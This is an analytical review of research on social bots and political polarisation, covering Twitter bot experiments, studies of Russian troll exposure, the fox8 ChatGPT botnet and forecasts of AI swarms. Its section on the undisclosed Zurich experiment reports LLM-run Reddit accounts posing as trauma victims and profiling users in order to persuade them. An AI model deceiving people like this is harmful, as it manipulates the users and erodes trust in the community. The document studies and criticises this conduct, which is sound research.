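Before and after the month, participants answered ten questions about policy, and the team combined their answers into a scale from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative). Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than other Republicans, after adjustment for their earlier answers. Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the parties therefore grew by about 0.14 points.

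The paper also gives larger figures for Republicans who complied more fully with the experiment.

| Republicans offered the bot | Number | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| All | 316 | 0.12 |
| Followed the bot all month | 181 | 0.19 |
| Answered some quiz questions correctly | 121 | 0.31 |
| Answered all quiz questions correctly | 53 | 0.60 |

Bail and colleagues write that the effect increased with compliance, but almost all of the increase comes from how they calculated it. Their method assumes that the offer affected only the people in the row, so it divides roughly the same total effect among fewer people. Multiplying each estimate by that row's share of the 316 gives between 0.10 and 0.12. The figure of 0.60 would be right only if people who followed the bot but missed a quiz question were unaffected, which is unlikely. The 0.12 does not depend on this assumption.

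The experiment tested the effect of exposure to the other side's real messages, not of deception, so it provides little evidence about bots that pass as people. But it suggests that a bot might widen a division without lying to anyone. The Republicans' reaction fits the models with "distancing" slightly better than the models in which people average what they read.

The team could not tell why this happened. None of their bots posted about politics from the participant's own side, so more political news of any kind might have had the same effect. The bots also retweeted only prominent people and organisations, who tend to be more partisan than ordinary voters. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month experiment on Facebook in which news from outlets on the other side reduced affective polarisation. Reading an opposing newspaper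 may annoy people less than reading opposing politicians, although the two experiments also measured different kinds of polarisation.

### Bots without opinions

Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021), in *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, used bots to find out what happens to a Twitter user who has no political preferences. From July to December 2019 they ran 15 bots, called "drifters", which liked, shared, replied and followed at random, 20 to 30 times a day. The drifters differed only in the first account they followed. Three drifters were assigned to each of five news sources: *The Nation* (left), *The Washington Post* (centre-left), *USA Today* (centre), *The Wall Street Journal* (centre-right) and *Breitbart News* (right). Each drifter then followed ten accounts chosen at random from its source's contacts and followers.

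Most drifters ended up among accounts that shared the politics of their first contact. This separation was strongest on the right, where a drifter's contacts were most likely to be connected to one another. In the feeds of drifters that started with *Breitbart News*, almost 15% of links led to low-credibility sources, more than in any other group, even though the team did not count *Breitbart News* itself as low-credibility. Drifters that started on the left moved towards the centre, while those that started on the right stayed there. Exceptions included a centre-right drifter that happened to follow CNN and ended up among liberals.

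Chen and colleagues found little sign that Twitter's feed caused these differences, because the posts in each drifter's feed had about the same political slant as the posts from the accounts that drifter followed. But they collected the posts through Twitter's API, which might not have returned exactly what the recommendation algorithm showed users.

The drifters show that an account can end up in an echo chamber without preferring one side's posts. However, the way they started made this more likely, because a newspaper's followers tend to resemble one another, and ten of the first 11 accounts each drifter followed were connected to the same source. The people who followed the drifters back also had preferences of their own.

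The team also used Botometer to score the drifters' contacts. The accounts that partisan drifters followed scored as more bot-like than those that centrist drifters followed, and scores were slightly higher on the right than on the left. The team suggests that bots may help to explain why right-wing drifters saw so many links to low-credibility sources. But Botometer often mistakes very active people for bots, so the partisan drifters may instead have followed more people who were very active.

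The statistical tests make this comparison look more certain than it is because they treat the 414 accounts followed by the right-wing drifters as independent observations. Only three drifters chose those accounts, and the choices depended on one another. One drifter that ended up in an unusual group could change the result considerably. The team kept the number of drifters small because a larger number could have spread misinformation or strengthened echo chambers.

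### Partisan bots that corrected people

A bot's apparent politics can also help it get a response. In *Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online*, Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2025) created 12 Twitter bots with American men's names, half presented as Democrats and half as Republicans, and bought each one 1,000 followers to make it look authentic. The bots replied to people who had shared political stories that the fact-checking site Snopes rated false, politely questioning the story and linking to the fact-check. In a random half of cases, the bot followed the person and liked three of their tweets the day before replying.

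The team sent 1,586 corrections. When the bot had not followed the person first, belonging to the same party made almost no difference to whether the person responded. When it had, people were 6.6 percentage points more likely to respond to a bot from their own party. Hostile or dismissive responses rose by 5.2 points and favourable ones by 1.4, though the rise in favourable responses could be due to chance. Following people first therefore got bots more attention, but there is little evidence that it made them more persuasive.

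When a bot from the other party had followed a person first, about 18% of its corrections did not arrive, compared with 4–6% in the other conditions. Martel and colleagues believe that many people had blocked the bot. The missing corrections make the remaining responses hard to compare. If the most hostile people block a bot before it can correct them, the correction will look better received than it would have been if everyone had received it.

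The team cites a later paper, *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*, in which bots that appeared to be Democratic, Republican or neutral followed Twitter users who had retweeted MSNBC or Fox News. The users were 12 times more likely to block accounts from the other party than accounts from their own. The researchers conclude that this kind of blocking helps to sort users by party. It would also limit the reach of a bot that openly supports one party, since many of the opponents it is meant to provoke may block it. A bot that pretends to support its audience's party would not have this problem.

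### Bots that broaden a discussion

Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested whether a bot could introduce views that a conversation lacked. They placed people in groups of four or five for a ten-minute text discussion about using AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot named Alex used a language model to compare the discussion with a list of arguments collected from 66 experts. It then posted an argument from the list that nobody had mentioned.

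The first experiment had 1,786 participants and the second had 2,611. The researchers randomly decided whether each group had a bot and how the bot was labelled.

| Label on the bot | Distinct arguments per group, first experiment | Distinct arguments per group, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | | 16.4 |
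| Alex (AI Moderator) | | 16.6 |

Groups with a bot discussed 0.8 to 2 more arguments on average than groups without one. The bot suggested up to three arguments, and the count included any that participants took up, so the extra arguments may all have been the bot's.

A bot openly labelled as an AI moderator increased the number of arguments that individual participants used. The version most like a social bot, which was called Alex and appeared to be a human participant, did so in the first experiment but not the second. Vuk and colleagues found no significant difference between bots with and without an AI label, which suggests that a bot can broaden a discussion without hiding that it is an AI.

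The bot did not make people contribute more equally. In the second experiment, participants felt they had less opportunity to take part when the bot was present. They also tended to find the discussion less representative of different views, even though it covered more arguments. The team chose a topic on which many people were still open to unfamiliar views, and did not measure whether participants' views moved closer together.

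Chatbots can also affect how people later talk to one another. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion of a social issue by talking to a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or presented both sides. People whose view was opposed were more likely to change their initial opinion, although they trusted the chatbot less. Those whose view was supported used more agreeable language with their human partner afterwards.

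Arguing with a chatbot that disagreed with them therefore seemed to make people more flexible, whereas seeing opposing messages from the Twitter bot made Republicans slightly more conservative. One possible reason is that the chatbot answered each person's own arguments, while the Twitter bot repeated politicians' messages and could not have a real exchange with people. But the chatbot experiment had only about 28 people in each condition, and they had agreed to prepare for a discussion.

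### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested LLM-run accounts on users of r/ChangeMyView who did not know they were in an experiment. In this Reddit community of almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters give a "delta" to commenters who change their view.

From November 2024 to March 2025, the accounts replied to 1,061 posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of the experiment, describes three versions. In the generic version, language models saw only the post. In the personalised one, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the software wrote 16 replies and used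 a language model to pick the best. A researcher checked that reply for harmful content before an account posted it.

| Comments | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% |
| People | 2.7% |

The AI comments did three to six times as well as people's comments, and the team says that no user raised concerns that an AI had written them. But the team randomised only which version of the AI replied to a post, not whether an AI or a person did. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote one careless sentence, while each AI comment was the best of 16. People also chose which posts to answer, and the team's software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.

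The team also discarded 583 of the 1,061 posts, or 55%, because someone later deleted them. If posters were more likely to keep a discussion that had changed their mind, excluding the deleted posts would exaggerate the AI's success. If the three versions had equal numbers of posts and no deleted post had produced a delta, the overall AI rate would fall from about 14.6% to 6.6%. This would still be more than twice the human rate of 2.7%, so the AI probably did better than the average commenter, though perhaps by much less than reported.

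Guessing a poster's personal characteristics added little or nothing, since the rates for the personalised and generic versions differed by only about one percentage point. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people and found much larger effects from further training, which increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and from better instructions, which increased it by up to 27%. In the Reddit experiment, however, the model trained on successful comments did worse than the models without that training.

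The accounts also used invented experiences to argue their case. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the accounts' comments after Reddit allowed the moderators to release them. The accounts claimed an identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma, in 43% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 65%. Jaidka and Ahmed did not measure whether these comments won more deltas, and the released data do not identify which version of the AI wrote each one. It is therefore unclear how much of the accounts' success came from good arguments and how much from false claims that readers could not check.

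A delta also doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. Users of r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments, which makes them much easier to persuade than people who encounter a bot in an ordinary political argument.

### The ethical objections

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended. In a post to the community the following month, the moderators objected that the community banned undisclosed AI and that they would have refused permission (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The moderators also objected to the profiling of users, and said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without consulting the ethics commission, which had approved values-based arguments.

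The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that the study would have been impossible if users had known. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

Others disagreed about the harm. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could work without that trust. Losing it would affect all members, including those who never received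 an AI reply. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company considered legal action. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers eventually decided not to publish, and the ethics committee planned stricter reviews.

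The moderators argued that the experiment had shown nothing new and pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the community's discussions. That comparison is not quite fair, because an archive can't show how a poster would have reacted to a new argument. But the researchers' case depends on the value of what they learned, and the lack of a proper human comparison group weakens it. They could have learned much of what they wanted to know about persuasion from volunteers who agreed to join a study and were told the details afterwards.

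Like the Zurich team, Martel and colleagues hid that their bots were automated. The ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let them run the bots without users' consent, and they never told the users, partly because a public message would have revealed that those users had shared false news. But the bots posted accurate corrections and, unlike the Zurich bots, did not invent traumas. The drifters had robot names and pictures, which avoided most of the deception.

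### How far short exposure moves attitudes

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with 8,883 people. The experiments did not use bots, but they provide a benchmark for the effects of briefly changing the political content people see. In three of them, people used an imitation of YouTube to watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations. For some people, three of the four agreed with the video just watched, and for others, only two did. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

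The slanted recommendations had no consistent effect on opinions about the issue or on dislike of the other party. The exceptions were two small effects in the third experiment, both in a conservative direction, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

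The experiments test slanted content less strongly than the length of the sessions suggests. Slanted recommendations changed the share of liberal videos that committed liberals and conservatives chose by only 6 and 12 percentage points, or a quarter to a half of one video over four choices. Among moderates, the first video, which the researchers assigned, sometimes had a larger effect than the smallest effect of recommendations that the experiments could detect. Liu and colleagues therefore show that somewhat more one-sided recommendations do little in the short term, but not that political videos have no effect. In the fourth experiment, they assigned whole sequences of videos, some of them increasingly extreme, and again found no substantial effect on attitudes.

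Republicans in the Twitter experiment shifted by 0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which equals 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about the smallest change the YouTube-style experiments could have detected, and it came after the Republicans were offered the chance to read 24 messages a day for a month. The comparison is rough because the two scales cover different questions, but it suggests that a few bot posts in a busy feed would usually change a person's political views too little to measure.

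Changing what people see for longer may not have a larger effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment during the 2020 American election in which researchers cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of 23,377 users. These users saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims.

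### Long campaigns, whole networks and hostile operators

None of the experiments with researchers' bots measured how years of exposure affect attitudes. A shift of 0.02 a month could become large if it accumulated, or stay small if people got used to the posts or forgot them. To find out, researchers would have to keep measuring the same people for years, and many would drop out or change their habits for other reasons.

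An experiment that assigns individuals at random can also miss effects that spread through a network. Suppose that bots move the people who see them by 4 points on a 100-point scale, and that these people then move their friends in the comparison group by 3 points. The measured difference would be only 1 point, although the bots had moved everyone by at least 3. Bots that push a topic into the trending list could affect both groups equally and so appear to have no effect. To measure such effects, researchers would need to assign whole communities that have little contact with each other, and they would need many of them because each counts as only one observation.

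Researchers also cannot ethically run the campaigns that people fear most. The bots in these Twitter experiments spread mostly harmless hashtags, acted at random, reposted established politicians or corrected false stories. A hostile operator could use thousands of accounts to insult people, invent evidence and keep using whichever tactics work. The Reddit accounts came closest because they lied about who they were, but they argued for all kinds of positions and had no political goal.

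Hostile operators also face obstacles that researchers have run into. Twitter's security measures stopped Martel and colleagues from sending some of the 2,000 corrections they had planned. On Reddit, users apparently did not notice the AI, but Reddit had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts by the time the moderators revealed the experiment.

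## Networks known to be fake, and what happened to people who saw them

Sometimes a platform, a leak, a criminal indictment or the operators' own mistake has already revealed which accounts in a network are fake. Researchers then don't need a bot score. They can find people who encountered the accounts and check whether those people changed. This method depends on the list of accounts being right, which outsiders often cannot check. When Twitter published its data on Russian accounts in 2018, it did not explain why it suspected each one.

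These lists also contain only the operations that somebody caught. Suppose 80 of 100 networks have careless operators and 20 have careful ones. If investigators catch half of the careless networks and a tenth of the careful ones, they will expose 40 careless networks and two careful ones. Careful operators run a fifth of all the networks but less than a twentieth of the exposed ones. If operators who hide well also persuade well, exposed networks will make such campaigns look weaker than they are. Exposed networks can also make campaigns look stronger than they are, because a network with a large audience is more likely to attract an investigator than one that nobody reads.

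### The Internet Research Agency

The best-studied exposed network belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that employed people to post under invented names. Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, describe its American campaign, based partly on a US indictment of February 2018 and a Senate Intelligence Committee report. The agency's English-language work began around 2014, and by July 2016 more than 80 employees were assigned to it. They posed as Americans, organised rallies, stoked racial divisions and tried to discourage minorities from voting. Some accounts addressed the right, while others tried to divide the left. The Senate committee concluded that the agency had acted on the Kremlin's orders to help Donald Trump and harm Hillary Clinton.

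In October 2018 Twitter published data on 3,841 accounts it had linked to the agency, including 2.9 million tweets in English. Almond and colleagues counted those posted between 9am and 9pm Russian time, the hours of the agency's day shift, and found the number fell by 35% on Russian public holidays. Automated posting would not fall on holidays, so people must have done much of the work. The drop doesn't show how much, because some staff may have worked on holidays or scheduled posts in advance. Some of the agency's accounts were automated, but studies of the agency are better evidence about deceptive accounts in general than about bots.

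### Contact with the agency's accounts in 2017

In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) tested whether the Internet Research Agency changed Americans' attitudes or behaviour, which no earlier study that they knew of had done. They studied 1,239 Democrats and Republicans who had answered surveys in October and November 2017 and had taken part in the team's earlier experiment with bots that retweeted opposing views. They matched the respondents' activity to a list of 4,256 agency accounts provided by Twitter. They counted direct contact, such as liking or retweeting an agency account's post, and indirect contact, such as following someone who mentioned one.

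About 19% of the respondents had some contact with the agency's accounts. This contact made up an average of only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets on Twitter. Respondents who mainly followed political accounts from their own side were the most likely to have interacted with the agency's accounts before the first survey.

To measure change, the team needed people whose first contact with the agency came between the two surveys. Only 44 qualified, and the team compared them with 1,106 people who had no contact. Two of the six measures covered affective polarisation, meaning how warmly people rated the other party and whether they would mind having its members as colleagues or in-laws. Two covered political views, and two covered how many political accounts people followed and how many of those shared their party. Contact with the agency made no significant difference to any of the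 six.

The study had only 44 people in one group, though, so it could easily have missed an effect. A simple comparison of groups this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Few political messages have an effect that large, which would mean that about two-thirds of the people with contact changed more than the average person without it, compared with half if contact had no effect.

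Bail and colleagues also ran a larger test covering February 2016 to April 2018, with 213 people who had contact and 1,017 who did not. By the same calculation, this test could reliably detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. It again found no significant effect, even among the 67 people with three or more interactions. But the only outcome available for the whole period was how people rated themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, which may rarely change.

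### Exposure before the 2016 election

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, studied the 2016 US presidential election. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and again just before the vote in November, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected all 1.2 billion posts made in the eight months before the election by the accounts these people followed, and searched for posts from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.

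The researchers found 786,634 posts from such campaigns in the respondents' timelines, 86% of them Russian. They could tell that a post was available in someone's timeline, but not whether the person saw it. Most of the posts arrived through retweets by ordinary users, which made up 75–80% of exposure by election day. People who followed none of the agency's accounts could therefore still encounter its messages.

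The exposure was extremely uneven. The last column below is a rough average calculated from the study's totals.

| Respondents | Share of exposures to Russian accounts | Posts per person in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% (about 15 people) | 70% | 32,000 |
| Next 9% | 28% | 1,400 |
| Remaining 90% | 2% | 10 |

The most exposed people had well over 100 posts a day from Russian accounts in their timelines, while the great majority had about one every three weeks. Strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

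Eady and colleagues estimate that the campaign could have reached 32 million Americans on Twitter. That figure counts anyone who had at least one Russian post in their timeline over eight months, so most of those people may have seen very little or none of the campaign.

The researchers then tested whether exposure was related to changes in people's positions over the campaign. They asked about eight policy issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and about general ideology, and found no meaningful relationship.

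Eady and colleagues' result for polarisation covers only *perceived* polarisation between two candidates. They asked respondents to place Trump and Clinton on the same scales and measured the distance between the two placements. This measure would not detect a respondent coming to despise Clinton's voters without changing their view of where she stood on tariffs. The evidence on dislike between the parties comes from Bail and colleagues' much smaller comparison.

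### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

A statistically insignificant result may just mean that the study was too small. Eady and colleagues therefore used equivalence tests to find how large a relationship they could rule out. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they ruled out relationships above 0.2 standard deviations. Their estimates averaged about 0.05 for issues and 0.06 for perceived polarisation.

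A limit of 0.2 standard deviations does not rule out effects that would matter in politics. Eady and colleagues cite a large field experiment in which targeted advertisements about political issues shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. The agency's posts could have had ten times that effect, about 0.1, and still been well below the limit.

For votes, the best estimate was that exposure reduced support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a reduction of 1.15 points to an increase of 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare this with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his narrowest win. Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points, but he would still have won the election if he had lost only that state.

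A person who switches from Clinton to Trump subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so a net switch of 0.78% of voters would change the margin by 1.56 points, more than enough to decide Wisconsin. But the interval applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. If they were also 21% of voters, the largest change in the national margin would be 0.21 × 1.56, or about 0.33 points. The agency's Twitter posts are therefore unlikely to have decided the election, unless they were far more effective in the decisive states than elsewhere.

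Both studies are observational, so people with and without exposure may have differed in ways that hid an effect. A strong Republican who already gave the border wall 100 out of 100 could not score it any higher. Counting posts that people never saw would also tend to push the estimates towards zero. But most of the agency's audience had little room to be persuaded, which is a reason to expect a small effect as well as one that is hard to measure.

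### Other platforms and indirect effects

A fair objection is that Bail and colleagues' main comparison covered only one month, when the agency was less active because Twitter had suspended many of its accounts earlier in 2017. The number of accounts active each day had fallen from about 300 to 100. The team's longer test and the study of the 2016 campaign largely address this objection, although neither can show the effects of years of exposure.

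Neither study covers Facebook or Instagram, where the agency was also active. Facebook estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-backed content over two years. Eady and colleagues point out that about 3.5 times as many Americans used Facebook as Twitter, so the campaign reached a similar share of each platform's users. Its effects could still have differed, and both teams warn against applying their results to other platforms.

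The agency may also have influenced people who never had its posts in their timelines, and this objection is harder to answer. Journalists could have quoted its accounts, or politicians could have repeated them. Almond and colleagues mention a report that two of Trump's sons and his adviser Kellyanne Conway had shared posts from one suspected Russian account, @TEN_GOP. If such posts changed what people were talking about, those with and without direct exposure would have changed together, and comparing the two groups would not detect the effect.

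Almond and colleagues used Russian holidays as a natural experiment to look for indirect effects. If the agency was helping Trump, his prospects should have dipped when its staff took the day off. They found that in betting markets for the 2016 election, the Democrats' odds were highest on Russian holidays and the Republicans' were lowest. They describe this as consistent with successful interference.

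The holidays are weak evidence of what the tweets did, though much better evidence of who wrote them. There were only about 14 before the election, because the markets opened in November 2014 and the researchers used seven holidays a year. One unusual day could therefore change the average considerably, and several of these days had important news of their own. In 2016, the Michigan primary was on 8 March and the mass shooting at an Orlando nightclub was on 12 June. The agency would also have had to influence traders very quickly for a single day's absence to show up in that day's prices. A campaign that slowly changes opinions would not produce that pattern.

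Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect through another indirect route, by convincing Americans that it had succeeded and so damaging their trust in elections.

### Error messages on Twitter

The agency needed dozens of employees to write in English. A language model can produce the text instead, and Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, found a network that apparently used one. They searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when it refused a request, because operators who post its output without checking it sometimes publish the refusals.

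The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Yang and Menczer examined 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people posting or sharing ChatGPT's answers, so the phrase alone does not prove that an account is automated.

Among the remaining accounts, Yang and Menczer noticed some that kept linking to the same three websites. The sites looked like news outlets, but they copied their articles from real publications and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer found 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to at least one of the three sites, and named the network "fox8" after one of them.

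The accounts had invented profiles and stolen photographs, often selfies. They followed one another in a dense and unusually even pattern, and any two of them were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as any two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase. A bot detector and tools for recognising AI-written text mostly failed to identify them, so the network was exposed by its operator's carelessness.

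About 81% of the 1,205 tweets in which the accounts revealed themselves were refusals to write something harmful or hateful. ChatGPT refuses harmful requests much more often than harmless ones, so this figure does not show what share of the operator's requests were for such material. If an operator made 1,000 requests for insults and 9,000 for cheerful comments, and the model refused 10% of the first and 0.1% of the second, insults would make up 10% of the requests but 92% of the refusals (100 of 109).

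Most of fox8's popular hashtags concerned cryptocurrency, so the network looks more like a commercial scheme than a political campaign. Its reach was probably small, since its accounts had an average of 74 followers each, about 14 of whom were other fox8 accounts. Yang and Menczer did not measure how many people saw the posts or believed them. They suspect that fox8 was "the tip of the iceberg", since more careful operators would filter out the error messages. That is plausible, but we can't estimate from fox8 how many other networks did so.

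The network of LLM-run accounts that Linvill and Warren described was more clearly political than fox8, since it targeted posts about American elections. It shows that operators have used language models for political ends, as people feared. As with fox8, we can't tell from the accounts and their posts alone whether readers changed their minds or grew more hostile.

### Forecasts of AI swarms

Much of the current concern is about systems more capable than fox8. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn of large groups of AI-controlled accounts that work together. The article later appeared in *Science*, according to the *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) of OSoMe, the social media observatory at Indiana University where Menczer works.

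Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm by five features. Its accounts keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions in real time. They also need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms. Fox8 had some of these features, with invented identities, shared goals and replies written for particular conversations. But Yang and Menczer thought its accounts followed preset rules and used ChatGPT only to produce text. They studied the network only on Twitter and reported no sign that it learned from people's responses.

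The article describes several ways swarms might do harm. They could make a view look widely held by voicing it in many communities at once, harass public figures until they withdrew, or cast doubt on courts and election officials. They could also fill the web with false material that later language models would be trained on. Schroeder and colleagues call these "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments respond. They also name trends that could limit the damage, such as growing scepticism towards unverified posts and a move to smaller communities.

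The article cites deepfakes already used in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which has copied articles across hundreds of websites. Those sites have few human visitors and may be meant mainly for the programs that collect text for training language models. These examples show that operators use AI and try to influence it, but not that a swarm has changed public opinion.

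The forecasts also differ on polarisation. In one, swarms create a false consensus that seems to bridge political divides. In another, they give each community its own version of reality and keep the groups apart. Both are possible, since the outcome in the averaging model depends on whether the two sides get the same message or different ones. A swarm would make it easier to write a separate message for every group, so it might divide people more effectively than older bots did, if its operator wanted that.

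Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency to argue that AI could remove the limits on campaigns run by people. They write that one percent of users "saw 70% of its content", which slightly misstates Eady and colleagues' finding that this group accounted for 70% of exposures. Many of those exposures could have been to the same posts. Schroeder and colleagues also say that the agency did not necessarily fail, because it wanted to spread distrust as well as change votes.

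Only 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in respondents' timelines, so most of the others reached almost nobody. A shortage of accounts therefore does not seem to have been the agency's main problem. AI would make it cheaper to write posts and run accounts, but ten times as many unread accounts would not have helped much. The agency would have gained more from accounts that undecided people chose to follow, or from messages that changed the minds of those who saw them.

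The undisclosed experiment on Reddit suggests that language models may help with persuasion, but its readers had asked for counterarguments. A swarm of AI accounts would still have to find an audience and compete with the kind of posts from news outlets and politicians that filled people's timelines in 2016. To learn whether it could, researchers would need to match an uncovered AI network to a panel of ordinary users, as Eady and colleagues did for the agency.

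### Partisan accounts run from abroad

In November 2025, X introduced "About this account", a feature that shows an account's country, when it joined and how often it has changed its username, according to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). Users soon found that some popular accounts that appeared to belong to American Trump supporters were based in other countries. One of them, @BarronTNews_, had more than 580,000 followers and gave its location as Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, but X placed it in Eastern Europe. Fortune (2025) reports that the account then described itself as a fan account "run by one guy".

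A foreign location does not show that an account is run by software or backed by a government. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, describes the operators as people overseas. If that is right, the accounts were not social bots, even where they misled followers about who ran them. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) notes that X shares revenue with popular creators, so some operators may simply have been posting about American politics to earn money.

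The locations may also be wrong. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) covers doubts about their accuracy. An American who travels, or who uses a service that routes internet traffic through another country, could look foreign, and a foreign operator could use the same kind of service to look American. Fortune adds that some users wrongly accused other accounts of being run from abroad. The feature did show that a large partisan audience can follow an account without knowing where its operator lives, but the account's follower count doesn't measure whether it made anyone more hostile.

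### The bots that supposedly fell silent

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a large Russian internet company. Reports soon spread that Russian propaganda bots had gone quiet. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said the strikes had reduced the number of bots promoting pro-Kremlin hate, but many technology researchers disputed his claim, Allnutt reports in *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*.

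The most striking evidence was a real chart from Cloudflare, an internet services company, showing that traffic from "verified bots" on Yandex's network had fallen almost to zero on 11 October. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, explains that verified bots are programs such as the crawlers that collect web pages for search engines. Cloudflare was counting their visits to websites, not posts by fake accounts on X or Facebook. A search company sends out fewer crawlers when its data centres lose power.

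Other evidence was anecdotal. DiResta (2026), in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?*, describes people who said that social media had suddenly become more pleasant, with fewer hostile replies. Deilmann (2026), in *Gekaufte Mehrheit*, mentions a data expert who had noticed accounts going quiet, many of them posing as Trump supporters or critics of the European Union. She adds that nobody had provided quantitative evidence of a link to the strikes, and that many pro-Kremlin networks operate outside Russia anyway.

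Lists of silent accounts are easy to compile after any event. If people are watching 1,000 suspicious accounts and each has a 5% chance of not posting on a given day, about 50 will be silent the day after a strike even if the strike had no effect. Someone who posts screenshots of only those 50 can make it look as if the network collapsed on a normal day.

The Russia-linked networks that LetsData monitors kept their usual weekly rhythm after the drone strikes, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*. A month later, Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, reported that the Ukrainian monitoring group CAT-UA had found indirect signs of a partial dip. Pro-Kremlin messaging on three of the five topics CAT-UA tracked fell on 8 and 11 October, when strikes halted two of the data centres.

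Both findings can be right, since the groups may have followed different networks and a weekly pattern can persist despite a brief dip. But a fall in three topics out of five is weak evidence. If messaging on each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on any day, the chance that at least three of the five would fall on both days is about 10%. The true chance could well be higher, because topics tend to rise and fall together with the news. Messaging on a topic can also include posts by people, who may have been talking about the strikes instead.

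A proper test would take accounts that investigators had identified before the strikes and count their daily posts for several months on either side. Almond and colleagues could do something similar for Russian holidays because Twitter had published millions of the agency's tweets. X could run this test with its own records, but outside researchers now have much less data, which, as DiResta notes, makes such claims harder to check.

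## What people believe about bots, and how suspicion itself divides

Bots might divide even people who have never read a bot's post, because anyone who believes the other side's accounts are bots has a reason to ignore them, whether or not the belief is true. Most people know enough about bots to form this suspicion. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (2024) cites survey figures showing that about two-thirds of Americans had heard of bots and 80% believed people used them maliciously.

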